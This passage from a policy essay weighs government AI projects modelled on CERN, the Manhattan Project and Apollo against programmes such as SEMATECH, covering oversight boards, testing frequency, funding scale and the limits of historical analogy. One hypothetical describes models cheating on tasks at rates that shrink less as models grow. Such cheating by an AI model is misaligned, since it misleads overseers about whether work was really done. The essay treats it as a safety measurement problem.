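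Hammond's project would answer to one government, and Congress could cut its budget in any year, as it did with the Superconducting Super Collider, a large particle accelerator. Frazier recounts that the House of Representatives voted to halt the collider in 1992, when CERN was working on a similar machine for about an eighth of the cost. The project would probably be safer in the Energy Department than in NIST, whose AI safety institute changed its name and remit within months of a new president taking office.

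A state project also concentrates power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who can release a model that may eventually harm millions of people, with an American president, who can launch nuclear weapons alone. Moving the decision to release a model from a chief executive to a project director would still leave it with one person. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Hammond's proposal should include such a board.

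### What would show failure, and what happens at the end

Security is the easiest part to test, because the project can hire skilled attackers and see whether they can steal a model. Safety is much harder to test. Brundage suggests a public debate about acceptable risk, and asks whether people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, a laboratory would need about three million independent attempts without a failure, and nobody can run such trials for a catastrophe.

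Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a more practical approach, which is to watch whether methods for reducing known faults still work as models grow. Suppose a training method cuts cheating on tasks from 20% to 2% in a small model, but only from 20% to 12% in a model ten times the size. The project should count this as evidence that it is falling behind, even though the larger model cheats less than before.

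A government project also needs to decide how often to test its models. Hastings-Woodhouse describes AI companies' 2025 testing rules in terms of *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as well as more computing. OpenAI tested again after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind after every sixfold rise. Over a 64-fold increase, these rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. A publicly funded project that trains models it expects to be dangerous has little excuse for choosing the loosest rule.

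Hammond's proposal makes failure hard to recognise. If his project trained a model that behaved dangerously, it would have succeeded in giving an early warning, which he argues might provide solid grounds for shutting everything down. If the model behaved well, the project would move on to a bigger one. Shutting down would require managers to recommend closing their own programme, which they rarely do, so an outside board should decide in advance which results would stop the training.

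Neither proposal explains how the project would end. Brundage asks how it could wind down gracefully but doesn't answer, and he leaves open how companies would make money from the results. If the group broke up after the third step, every member could demand a copy of the most powerful model, and several competing owners would then hold it. The founding agreement should require the members either to keep the model in the secure data centre under a custodian or to destroy it. Hammond sets no end date. The original Manhattan Project handed its laboratories to a civilian commission in 1947, and the Energy Department still funds several of them, so that precedent suggests a permanent organisation. Legislators should at least have to vote on whether to renew the project.

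### The Apollo alternative and the closest precedents

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, whereas Hammond's plan is meant to find dangers early. Chessen and Martell (2025) reply in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Apollo moon programme is a better model because it was civilian, public and good for education and industry. They argue that secrecy would make people distrust AI, as they came to distrust nuclear power, and that a secret race could provoke China, which is very good at building infrastructure quickly.

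Chessen and Martell's point about secrecy also applies to Hammond's proposal. His riskiest experiments need secrecy, but his testing methods and most of his interpretability research don't, and other laboratories could check them if they were public. Chessen and Martell's comparison with Apollo is weaker as a plan, because Apollo had one goal, with a deadline, that anyone could check. They list seven aims, including wider use of AI, better data, more energy and diplomacy. Safety and security research is only one of these, and it could easily lose out to projects with more visible benefits.

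| Proposal | Most similar programme | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage's CERN for AI | SEMATECH, because rivals would develop equipment they all need | SEMATECH's members stayed competitors, while Brundage's would eventually build their main product together |
| Hammond's Manhattan Project | The Exascale Computing Project, because the Energy Department would supply the machines and work with companies | The exascale project had a measurable target and willing companies |
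| Chessen and Martell's Apollo programme | Strategic Computing, because it would advance technology and applications at once | It aims at everyday civilian use rather than military systems |

Brundage's and Hammond's plans both include a secure data centre where outside researchers could study the strongest models, which the companies would keep. This part of the plans does fairly well on the six questions. Engineers could build the centre with current chips, and no company has much reason to provide it for everyone. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange this kind of access. One government could afford to start, since Isambard-AI cost about £225 million, though a highly secure version would cost more.

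Brundage's joint project to build stronger AI should wait, because it needs a solution to an unsolved problem and the secrets that companies guard most closely. Hammond's tiers are regulation, so a legislature should debate them that way rather than as part of a research budget.

### What public money can influence

SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year, half of which came from its members. Its budget was about 6% of the $3.2 billion that the American chip companies in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on research in 1991. The true share was lower because the sample left out IBM and AT&T.

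Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million, or roughly $36 million. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing that November. That is about $7.7 million an hour, so Anthropic took in as much as the British fund in less than five hours. Revenue is not research spending, but if Anthropic spent 1% of it on safety research, that would come to $170 million in three months, almost five times the fund.

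Spending on the same subject is a fairer comparison. SEMATECH's planned budget would have raised American research on chip manufacturing by about a third, far more than 6%. For AI, the Centre for Future Generations claims that companies put only about 2% of their research budgets into safety, though the think tank is campaigning for a European laboratory and so has a reason to stress the gap. If the leading developers spent $100 billion a year on research, 2% would be $2 billion, and the British fund's $36 million would increase that by less than 2%. On a neglected subject where they employ 20 people at $1 million each, the same $36 million would nearly triple spending.

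A fund of this size can therefore change which neglected questions people study, bring mathematicians or economists into the field, and pay for evidence that companies have little reason to publish about their own methods. It can't set the pace of AI development, match industry salaries, repeat a frontier training run or make developers use what it produces. A good test gains much more influence if a regulator requires it or a large customer asks for the result, and neither costs the fund anything.

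Building frontier models with public money would take far larger sums. Hammond put the Manhattan Project's total cost at $24 billion after inflation and GPT-4's training at no more than $200 million, so in 2023 the same money would have paid for at least 120 such models. Today $24 billion is about four months of Anthropic's revenue. Chessen and Martell instead measure the project as a share of national income, about 0.4% a year, which would be $100 billion today. That share was the peak rather than the average, but their figure is the better guide to the political effort involved.

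European plans face the same problem of scale. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each unit contains two GPUs, so the laboratory would need over 70 times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has. Two research groups asked for €100 billion over six years, according to Science|Business. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports plans for a non-profit laboratory in Europe. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new laboratory of this kind would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. A laboratory that trained smaller models to study safety questions would not have to catch up with the leading companies.

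### How far the old programmes are a guide

All this advice rests on a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known. Suppose half of all large programmes fail, for unrelated reasons. Any three then have a one-in-eight chance of all failing. A historian who looks at ten features, each shared by a different three programmes, has about a 74% chance of finding at least one that seems to guarantee failure. Famous programmes also leave more records than obscure ones, and a project that an agency dropped after six months may leave none.

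Well-informed people at the time often guessed wrong. Webre expected SEMATECH to add to its members' research, but the best-known later study contradicts this. Bibel expected specialised computers for logic programs to prevail eventually, which they did not. These mistakes were not obvious then, though they may seem so to an official who reads these histories now.

The lessons that hold up best have causes that someone can check today, without counting old programmes. Companies may spend less on a subject when a government funds it, and an agency can measure this by asking for their budgets. Competing companies protect the knowledge that wins them customers, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have so far reported sharing attack methods and safety procedures rather than training methods. If a programme's leaders all leave at once, the reasons for its decisions are lost unless someone has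 written them down.

The earlier programmes mostly aimed to help industries compete, so their market results are weak evidence about safety research. We can't infer from Britain's weak sales after Alvey that alignment research will fail, or from SEMATECH's recovery of market share that a testing consortium will work. Safety has no equivalent of market share, because its best result is that no accident happens. This makes it even more important to collect good evidence from the start.

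For decades the US government paid for most university research in computing, and DARPA could support a new kind of computer by buying the first few. AI companies now have far more money and customers, so an agency probably can't steer the technology through its purchases. MOSIS and the exascale project are better guides, because in both a public body bought from much larger commercial manufacturers and concentrated on what researchers needed.

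Analogies with nuclear weapons have another weakness. Gibbons notes that people have compared AI to more than fifty things and that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. Governments kept the bomb to themselves, whereas AI companies release their models to the public. Much of the danger comes from what people do with those models afterwards, which a secret laboratory can't fully study.

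An official can check whether a historical lesson applies to a new programme by writing down what it predicts. If SEMATECH is a good guide to a consortium for AI testing, the members will probably agree on shared test methods within the first year or so, while keeping their training methods secret. If they haven't agreed on any tests by then, the official should stop relying on SEMATECH and reconsider the design before paying for a second year.
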